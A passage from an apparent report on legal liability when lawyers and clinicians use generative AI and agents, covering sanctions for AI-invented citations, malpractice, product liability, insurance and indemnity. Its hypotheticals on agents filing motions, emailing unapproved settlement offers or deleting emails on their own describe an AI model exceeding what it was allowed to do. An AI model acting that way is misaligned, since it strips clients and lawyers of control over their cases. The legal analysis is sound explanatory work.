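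In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute about legal fees, both sides cited cases that AI had invented. Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case on 8 June, the law firm Steptoe reported. She also barred the two out-of-state lawyers from appearing in her federal district for two years. She criticized their "practice of blindly relying on technology". Both clients had to find new lawyers, although neither had used the AI.

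AI can also invent facts. In September, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction (The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). A citation checker would not catch this, so the lawyer has to compare the brief with the trial record. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* warns that a court may strike a filing that contains invented facts or invented law.

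Some lawyers have avoided serious punishment by admitting the problem quickly. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, an Oregon trademark case, a firm promptly acknowledged two AI-generated citations, took steps that satisfied the judge, and received no sanction (NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles*, 2026). In May 2026, a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up clear procedures at her firm, but did not fine her (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). In February, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

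Honesty doesn't guarantee leniency, though. The three lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* admitted the error at their first opportunity and apologised, but the court still removed them from the case and referred them for possible discipline. A lawyer can be fairly confident that lying will make the penalty worse, but much less sure how far honesty will reduce it.

### When the firm pays

Rule 11 makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. Castel applied this rule to the firm in *Mata*. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, two firms had to pay a combined $31,100, and no individual lawyer was sanctioned.

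Butler Snow avoided sanctions partly because its lawyers' errors were in a kind of motion that Rule 11 doesn't cover. Using her inherent power, Judge Manasco asked only whether the firm itself had acted in bad faith, and its policy and warnings were good evidence that it hadn't. If the same errors had appeared in an ordinary motion, the firm would have been presumed jointly responsible and would have had to argue that a partner ignoring its policy was an exceptional circumstance.

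The errors were still expensive for the firm. It hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, to look for more, and 28 lawyers checked over 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. The review probably cost far more than the fines courts were imposing at the time, and Butler Snow promised not to charge the state for it.

A good AI policy protects a firm more than it protects the lawyer who breaks it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee filed a brief with false quotations attributed to real cases, then submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. The court did not punish the firm, but it ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself.

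Above the Law reported that a federal prosecutor who had filed AI-generated errors and given misleading explanations resigned before a judge had decided whether the whole office should share the sanctions.

Courts didn't punish vendors in these decisions because Rule 11 applies to lawyers, firms and parties, and a software company is usually none of these in its customer's case. It has signed nothing and made no promise to the court. A judge often doesn't need to know which product a lawyer used. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) covers 114 American cases involving lawyers, only 34 of which identified the tool. A lawyer who thinks the vendor should bear some of the cost has to bring a separate claim.

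### Bar discipline after a court sanction

A court can remove a lawyer from a case or from its own list of approved lawyers, but a state's disciplinary system decides whether the lawyer can keep practising there. In November 2023, Colorado's disciplinary judge approved a suspension of a year and a day for Zachariah Crabill, who had used ChatGPT to prepare a motion. He had to serve 90 days and would avoid the rest if he completed two years of probation. When the trial judge questioned his citations, Crabill had falsely blamed a legal intern. Six days later, he admitted using ChatGPT.

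A referral to the bar may be the most serious part of a court's order, because ninety days without work can cost a lawyer much more than the $5,000 fine in *Mata*. Manasco and Clarke both sent their rulings to bar authorities. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reported that a Florida appeals court did the same after finding at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. A referral does not prove that a lawyer broke a conduct rule. The disciplinary agency does its own investigation, which may take a year or more.

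Discipline is also the natural way to enforce the supervision rules. A disciplinary agency can ask for a firm's training records and interview its staff, while a judge usually wants to resolve the problem and return to the case. An agency could also charge conduct like Lunsford's under Rule 5.1 without having to show bad faith.

### Which duty do courts rely on?

Federal trial judges rely mainly on the duty that comes with signing and filing a document. They enforce it through Rule 11 where they can and through inherent power where they can't. Relying on this duty suits them because they can see who signed a document without investigating how a firm works. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case from Wyoming, the judge fined the lawyer who drafted the motions $3,000. He also fined two colleagues $1,000 each for letting their names go on the motions, even though nobody had sent them a copy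 or told them about the AI. They were allowed to leave the drafting to someone else, but they still had to make sure that the cited law was real.

Judges less often base a sanction mainly on Rule 3.3, because they would have to find that the lawyer knew the citation was false. But candour greatly affects the penalty. The lawyers in *LNU* and *Couvrette* received harsher penalties because of what they did after someone noticed the errors.

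Courts have cited Rules 5.1 and 5.3 least often, even where the underlying problem was poor supervision. Clarke punished Murphy under a local rule, and Manasco punished Lunsford under the court's inherent power. These are prominent decisions and not a representative sample, but they suggest that sanctions cases will rarely depend on whether an AI agent is an "assistant" under Rule 5.3, because a lawyer who signs unchecked work can be sanctioned either way.

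### What Charlotin's database can show

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had identified 2,184 cases worldwide by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). The worldwide total had risen by about five a day from 1,455 on 17 May, although some additions may be older decisions that he had only just found.

Charlotin normally includes a case if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material that AI invented. He also includes some decisions in which a judge discussed suspected AI use without confirming it. He leaves out accusations that no court took up, false citations with no link to AI, and AI use that caused no such error.

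The total is therefore not a count of punished lawyers. UNC Law Library reported that about 60% of the American cases in June 2026 involved people representing themselves. The database also misses invented cases that nobody noticed or that lawyers corrected before a judge wrote about them. Other counts are lower. In early June, when Charlotin had listed 1,058 American cases, Lexis had put its warning about unverified citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

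Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in her 114 cases had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were lawyers working alone. This does not prove that small firms make more mistakes with AI, because most American law firms are small and the study did not account for how many filings each kind of firm makes. Large firms can also afford staff to check citations before filing. Of the 34 cases that named a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's products, so buying specialised legal software did not remove the risk.

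### If an agent files, sends or deletes something by itself

All these decisions concern false text that people put before a court, and none involved an agent that filed, sent or deleted something on its own. Charlotin's database tracks invented content, so it would not include a case in which an agent filed an accurate motion that the client had decided against.

The false-citation cases are most useful when an agent files a document. Under the federal civil rules, a filing counts as signed by a lawyer if it is made through her electronic account, she authorised it, and her name is in the signature block. A lawyer who gives an agent her login and tells it to file routine motions has probably authorised them all, much as Lunsford let Cranford use his name. She would then be responsible for checking each one.

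The answer is less clear if she told the agent only to prepare a draft. She could argue that she had not authorised the filing. The release of Chism and Potter would help her, since their names had also appeared on documents they had no part in. But they had no control over what Cranford filed, whereas she chose to give the agent a working login. If Rule 11 did not apply, a judge could still use inherent power but would have to decide whether giving the agent that access was careless enough to amount to bad faith. An honest mistake in the settings probably would not meet that test.

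The cases are a weaker guide to what an agent sends outside court. Suppose an agent emails the other side a settlement offer that the client never approved. The email is not a court filing, so Rule 11 would not apply, and the lawyer has told the court nothing false. The conduct rules on competence, communication and supervision would matter much more, and the bar would be more likely than the judge to enforce them.

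A federal rule covers electronic evidence that a party should have kept but lost. If the party did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, a judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as dismissing the case, require proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. If an AI agent deletes old emails to save storage, that is weak evidence of such intent. However, the client would find it harder to show that he took reasonable steps if the firm had told him to keep his emails and he left the agent running.

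Court rulings on how lawyers should act after an error apply to agents with little change. A lawyer who discovers that an agent has made an unauthorised filing should promptly tell the court what the agent did, withdraw the document, keep the log and cut off the agent's access. Murphy had to pay because he knew there was a problem and still checked nothing. A lawyer who lets an agent keep its login after one mistaken filing would similarly have trouble explaining a second.

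## Who pays when an agent harms a client or a patient?

An AI agent owns nothing and can't be a defendant, so an injured client or patient has to sue the professional, the firm or hospital, or the company that made the agent. The professional or their employer usually pays first, often through an insurer. A contract with the vendor may then shift the cost, sometimes to a party that did little to cause the harm.

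### Four claims and what each requires

| Claim | Against | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional negligence, or malpractice | The lawyer or clinician | A duty, care below the professional standard, and harm that proper care would have avoided | The profession has not settled how closely to check an agent |
| Vicarious liability | The employer of whoever was careless | A wrong by an employee in the course of the job, but no fault by the employer | Software is not an employee |
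| Negligent selection or supervision | The firm or hospital | Carelessness in choosing, configuring or monitoring the agent, and resulting harm | The evidence is in the hospital's and vendor's files |
| Product liability | The developer or seller | A defect in the product, and harm that the defect caused | Courts disagree about whether software is a product |

Suppose the clinic renewed the patient's blood-pressure drug despite a scanned letter reporting a dangerous potassium level, and the patient then had a cardiac arrest. In a malpractice claim, the patient's expert would have to testify that a reasonable physician would have looked for outside results or used an agent that flags documents it can't read. The patient must also show that this would have prevented the cardiac arrest. If the letter arrived after the patient collapsed, reading it would not have prevented the arrest.

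A client who sues a law firm in effect has to win two cases. The woman who fell on the staircase must first show that the firm was her lawyer and carelessly missed her deadline. Then she must show that she would have won her case against her landlord. If a jury would have valued her injuries at $40,000 but put a quarter of the blame on the wine she drank, her loss is $30,000. In many states, her loss is zero if the landlord could never have paid.

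Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer was careful. A hospital would have to pay if a nurse on its staff ignored the agent's warning. Many hospital physicians are independent contractors, whom this rule generally doesn't cover, but a patient can sometimes argue that the hospital presented them as its own staff.

A claim for negligent selection or supervision doesn't depend on a mistake by any clinician. The patient could argue that the hospital knew outside results usually arrive as scans, yet bought a renewal agent that couldn't read scans and never tested how it would handle them. Even a good physician might have had no chance to notice the problem.

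Product liability is the main legal basis for suing the developer. To prove a design defect, claimants in many states must show a reasonable alternative design, such as an agent that stops when it finds an unreadable document. Makers of the most heavily reviewed medical devices are largely immune from such claims because federal approval overrides state law, but most AI devices reach the market through a lighter review that gives their makers less protection. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from a malpractice insurance programme for nurses, lists this immunity among the factors that determine whether a patient can get redress.

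Law firm clients have a harder time than patients bringing product liability claims, which generally cover injury and property damage but not purely financial loss. Most legal mistakes only cost the client money. A client whose agent-drafted contract omits a payment clause will therefore usually have to sue the law firm, even if the software caused the error.

Proving what caused the harm is difficult for every party. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to learn how an AI product works, to propose a better design or to prove that the product caused the harm. He also expected defendants to blame one another. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, also describes the difficulty of proving causation when nobody can explain a system's output. An agent may be easier to investigate than an image classifier in one respect,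 because a good log shows which documents the agent opened.

The European Union has removed some of these obstacles. Its new product liability directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. England still relies on a 1987 statute that does not clearly cover software.

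### Why the law treats an agent as an instrument

The term "AI agent" is misleading in this part of the law. A legal agent is a person or organisation that agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, excludes computer programs and calls them "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions unexpectedly, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

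Contract law usually binds users to the agreements their AI agents make. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no one knew about or reviewed its actions. If a law firm's agent orders $9,000 of deposition transcripts, the firm probably has to pay for them.

In negligence, the same approach can protect the user. If a well-trained paralegal carelessly emails a client's medical records to a stranger, the firm is vicariously liable however well it supervised her. If an agent sends the same email, no employee has been careless, so the client must show that a person was. Similarly, a driver who maintained his car properly is not liable if the brakes fail without warning. The firm could therefore owe less because it replaced a paralegal with software, which is hard to justify to the client.

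This gap is narrower where the professional had a personal duty to do the task. A lawyer who misses a filing date has usually breached her own duty, whether a secretary, a calendar program or an agent was tracking the date. Courts could close the rest of the gap by treating an agent's error as if an employee had made it.

A software vendor can be a legal agent even though its software cannot. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against a vendor as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The ruling concerned employment statutes, so it is only weak evidence of how a court might treat a vendor of legal or medical software.

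### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not responsible for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

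The decision came from an online small-claims body and does not bind any American court. It also rested on negligence. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the airline had given him no information about how the chatbot worked. An operator with test results and logs would have had a better defence.

The reasoning still fits professional services well. If an intake agent told the woman that she had two years to sue when her deadline was the following Thursday, the firm could hardly argue that it wasn't responsible for what the agent told her. Her claim would be stronger than Moffatt's in one respect, because people have more reason to rely on a law firm's website for a legal deadline than on an airline's chatbot for a fare rule.

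### Blamed for ignoring AI, or for following it

Jurors may blame a physician more if AI software caught a problem the physician missed. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, published in NEJM AI in June 2025. More than 1,300 people acted as mock jurors, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed that caused irreversible damage or a lung cancer that killed the patient. The researchers varied what the AI had found and whether the jurors learned its error rate.

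These are the shares of jurors who sided with the patient:

| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI had flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI had flagged it, and jurors saw how often such alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |
| The radiologist had used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI had missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

Disagreeing with the AI raised the rate at which the radiologist was found liable by about 17 percentage points in the first case and 13 in the second, compared with using no AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the rate fell by a much smaller amount. A radiologist who buys such a tool therefore takes on a legal risk that agreement with the tool barely offsets.

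The error rate was very helpful in the brain bleed case but made little difference in the cancer case. Hospitals should still collect and keep error rates so that defence lawyers can show them to juries. The study was limited because each participant judged a short written case alone, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors. The scenarios also included only real abnormalities, so the AI's warning was always correct.

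Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported Bernstein's concern that radiologists will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. One partial remedy is for the radiologist to read the scan twice. Penn State explained that in a follow-up study using the same brain bleed case, 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 53% blamed a radiologist who read it twice.

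In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose patient came to harm. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the physician's risk of liability. Rejecting unusual advice and giving standard care brought no similar protection, so physicians can face blame for departing from the AI even when they do what most of their colleagues would do.

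These judgments came from laypeople. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) points out that some countries leave liability to court-appointed experts instead of jurors. American jurors would also hear from expert witnesses. *The new malpractice frontier* (Medical Economics, 2025) suggests that the standard of care may evolve to include AI, in which case a physician who refuses to use a proven tool could be negligent.

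An agent would make this problem more common. If a physician rejects five of an agent's 80 renewals in a morning, the log contains five disagreements that a patient's lawyer could later show to a jury. It also contains the 75 renewals she approved, perhaps seconds apart. Her best protection is probably the written reason the Federation of State Medical Boards already expects for each rejection, although nobody has tested how much it would influence jurors.

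### How the American Medical Association would divide responsibility

On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association published an issue brief on liability for clinical AI that would assign responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent or reduce harm. According to *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, developers would be responsible for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise.

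In the case of the patient with high potassium, the developer would be responsible for an agent that skips scanned letters without reporting it, and the hospital for using that agent in a clinic where outside results arrive as scans. The physician's responsibility would depend on the approval screen. She had a real chance to prevent the harm if the screen warned about an unread document and she clicked "approve" anyway, but very little chance if it showed only "last potassium normal". Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reported the association's view that physicians shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of its development and deployment is beyond their control.

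The framework also targets vendors' indemnity clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). In such a clause, one party promises to repay another's losses from a lawsuit. If a hospital makes this promise to its vendor, holding the vendor responsible under the framework has little practical effect, because the hospital pays.

The AMA had promised in earlier principles to seek limits on physicians' liability for AI. In November 2026 it went further than the brief and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products they used as intended injure patients. Its new policy would make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors from products they required physicians to use. It would also require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations (Bettelheim,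 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Neither the brief nor the policy changes the law.

Hospitals generally agree that developers should monitor how their systems perform, because hospitals may be unable to find the flaws in an opaque product. But hospitals remain the obvious defendants. Tanner reported that Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control agents and take responsibility for them. The hospitals' argument is strong when the model has a hidden flaw, but weak when the hospital chose a bad setting, since the vendor may never see how the hospital configured the agent.

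Device makers want less regulation than the AMA does. Their trade group, AdvaMed, has urged the FDA to keep its current methods for generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk. In contracts, developers often leave final medical decisions to the physician. That is reasonable for software that offers a suggestion, but much less so for an agent marketed as sparing the physician from having to decide.

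Patients' lawyers have reason to oppose a liability shield for physicians. Domnick (2026), a lawyer, argues in *Can independent medical judgment survive AI in medicine?* that the real risk is the loss of independent judgment as physicians stop challenging the algorithm. A shield would remove one of their reasons to challenge it. It could also leave patients uncompensated. A patient who can't sue the physician may have to prove a defect in complicated software, and few lawyers would pay for that work in a case worth $50,000. Mandatory insurance for AI companies would help only the patients who win. Legislators could avoid most of this problem by making the shield apply only when an insured vendor or hospital has accepted the physician's share of the liability.

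Other proposals could more directly reduce what patients recover. According to Nonalgorithmic, the latest version (September 2026) of the Cicero Institute's model bill would cap damages for pain and other non-financial harm when a patient sues a company taking part in a supervised trial. It would also protect the physician the company names as medical director from automatic professional liability for the AI's output.

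### Who finally pays $1 million

Suppose the patient sues over the cardiac arrest and wins $1 million. The jury puts 20% of the fault on an independent physician, 30% on the hospital and 50% on the vendor. The state makes each defendant pay only its own share. But in its contract, the hospital promised to repay the vendor for any claim that arises from clinical use.

| | Share of fault | Pays the patient | Final cost if the hospital repays the vendor | Final cost if the vendor had promised to repay the hospital |
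|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Hospital | 30% | $300,000 | $800,000 | $0 |
| Vendor | 50% | $500,000 | $0 | $800,000 |

The patient receives $1 million under either contract because she signed neither. But under the indemnity clause, the hospital pays 80% of the loss even though it was 30% at fault. If the hospital employed the physician, it would also be vicariously liable for the physician's $200,000 share and could end up paying everything. Many courts read indemnity clauses narrowly when a company seeks repayment for its own negligence, so the vendor might not recover the full $500,000 if the wording was vague.

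The hospital's insurer may not cover the vendor's share, because liability policies often exclude obligations that the policyholder has only because of a contract. The hospital could then recover its own $300,000 from the insurer but have to pay the vendor's $500,000 itself. A hospital's risk manager should therefore show the clause to the insurer before signing it.

A cap on the vendor's liability can leave the hospital nearly as badly off. In some states the patient may collect the whole judgment from one defendant, who must then recover the others' shares from them. If she collects $1 million from the hospital, and the hospital's contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees of $60,000, the hospital may recover only $60,000 from the vendor and the physician's $200,000 share, leaving it to bear $740,000.

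The patient loses money when a defendant can't pay or has immunity. If each defendant owes only its own share and the vendor has gone bankrupt with $100,000 of insurance, she receives $600,000. If a new law also shields the physician and nobody takes over his 20%, she receives $400,000.

NSO advises healthcare providers to use their bargaining power while vendors are competing for customers. It says they should ask for indemnification, adequate insurance for the developer and an agreement that the disclaimers in the developer's terms of use don't apply. A large hospital may succeed, but a physician with a small practice who accepts standard terms online has little chance to negotiate.

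Law firms are in a similar position, except that they can't easily pass the cost to their clients. Model Rule 1.8(h) forbids lawyers from limiting their malpractice liability in advance unless an independent lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. A firm may therefore owe its client the full value of a lost $300,000 claim even if its vendor's liability to the firm is capped at $10,000.

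### What malpractice insurance covers

Many malpractice policies do not mention AI. That usually helps the professional, because they cover negligence in professional services whatever tools the professional used. A lawyer who fails to notice an agent's mistake in a contract has probably made an ordinary insurable error.

Coverage is harder to establish when an agent acts without anyone's knowledge. A policy normally covers the services of the people and firms it insures. When the intake agent sends its engagement letter, the insurer might argue that no lawyer provided any service. The firm would reply that the letter went out in its name as part of its legal practice. The firm probably has the better argument, but the woman could wait a long time for her money while the two sides dispute coverage.

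Explicit exclusions are a more serious problem. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard insurance wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. These policies don't usually cover professional mistakes, so the exclusions matter more for other risks, such as a defamatory statement by a firm's public chatbot. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that would apply to almost any claim arising from the use of AI and extends to errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional services. If a firm's policy contained such wording, one agent working on routine letters could leave much of the firm's work uninsured.

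Firms should also check the limits of their ordinary insurance. Lawyers' policies commonly exclude fines and court sanctions, so a lawyer sanctioned for citing an invented case may have to pay personally. A professional who tells an insurer that the practice doesn't use AI, when an agent has been answering its email, also gives the insurer a reason to contest a claim.

An American lawyer may have no insurance. Oregon and Idaho require it of lawyers in private practice, but most states don't. Solicitors' firms in England must have cover of at least £2 million or £3 million per claim, depending on how they are organised. Their insurers may use only the exclusions that the regulator allows, which don't include a general exclusion for AI. A small business harmed by Garfield's software can therefore be more confident than most American clients that the defendant is insured.

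Medical malpractice cover also varies. Some states and many hospitals require physicians to carry it. A physician who works with an agent needs to know whether the hospital's policy covers her when she approves the agent's work for patients she has never seen. Anderson thought Doctronic's malpractice cover might be an early sign that technology companies will share some liability.

### Claims so far

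The best-known lawsuits concern simpler software or consumer chatbots, not agents that act for a lawyer or clinician. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a wrongful-death case before the Alabama Supreme Court, a family sued after a heart screening program failed to identify a young man's risk. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim. Although the family had not signed the agreement, it helped the developer by showing what the company had and had not undertaken to do. A developer could find it harder to use this defence for an agent that places orders by itself.

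Reuters reported in February 2026 that two Texas patients had brought product claims against Acclarent, which made the surgical navigation system used in their sinus operations. Both suffered strokes after surgery and allege that the system's AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent, said there was no credible evidence of a causal link. The patients will have to separate the software's effect from the surgeon's movements, which would be easier if the system kept a record of what it displayed.

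Cases about consumer chatbots have gone further in addressing whether AI software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by the mother of a boy who died by suicide. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on whether the app was a product.

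Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Chicago in March 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled with the company. The insurer wants compensation for the cost of responding to her filings.

A client's own claim would usually be against the lawyer. Joanne Couvrette's side lost its case over a family winery partly because of invented citations, but her claim against her lawyer might be weak. The judge found persuasive evidence suggesting that she used AI to write the briefs herself. If she did, her lawyer could argue that she caused much of her own loss. She would also have to prove that the winery claims would have succeeded with real citations.
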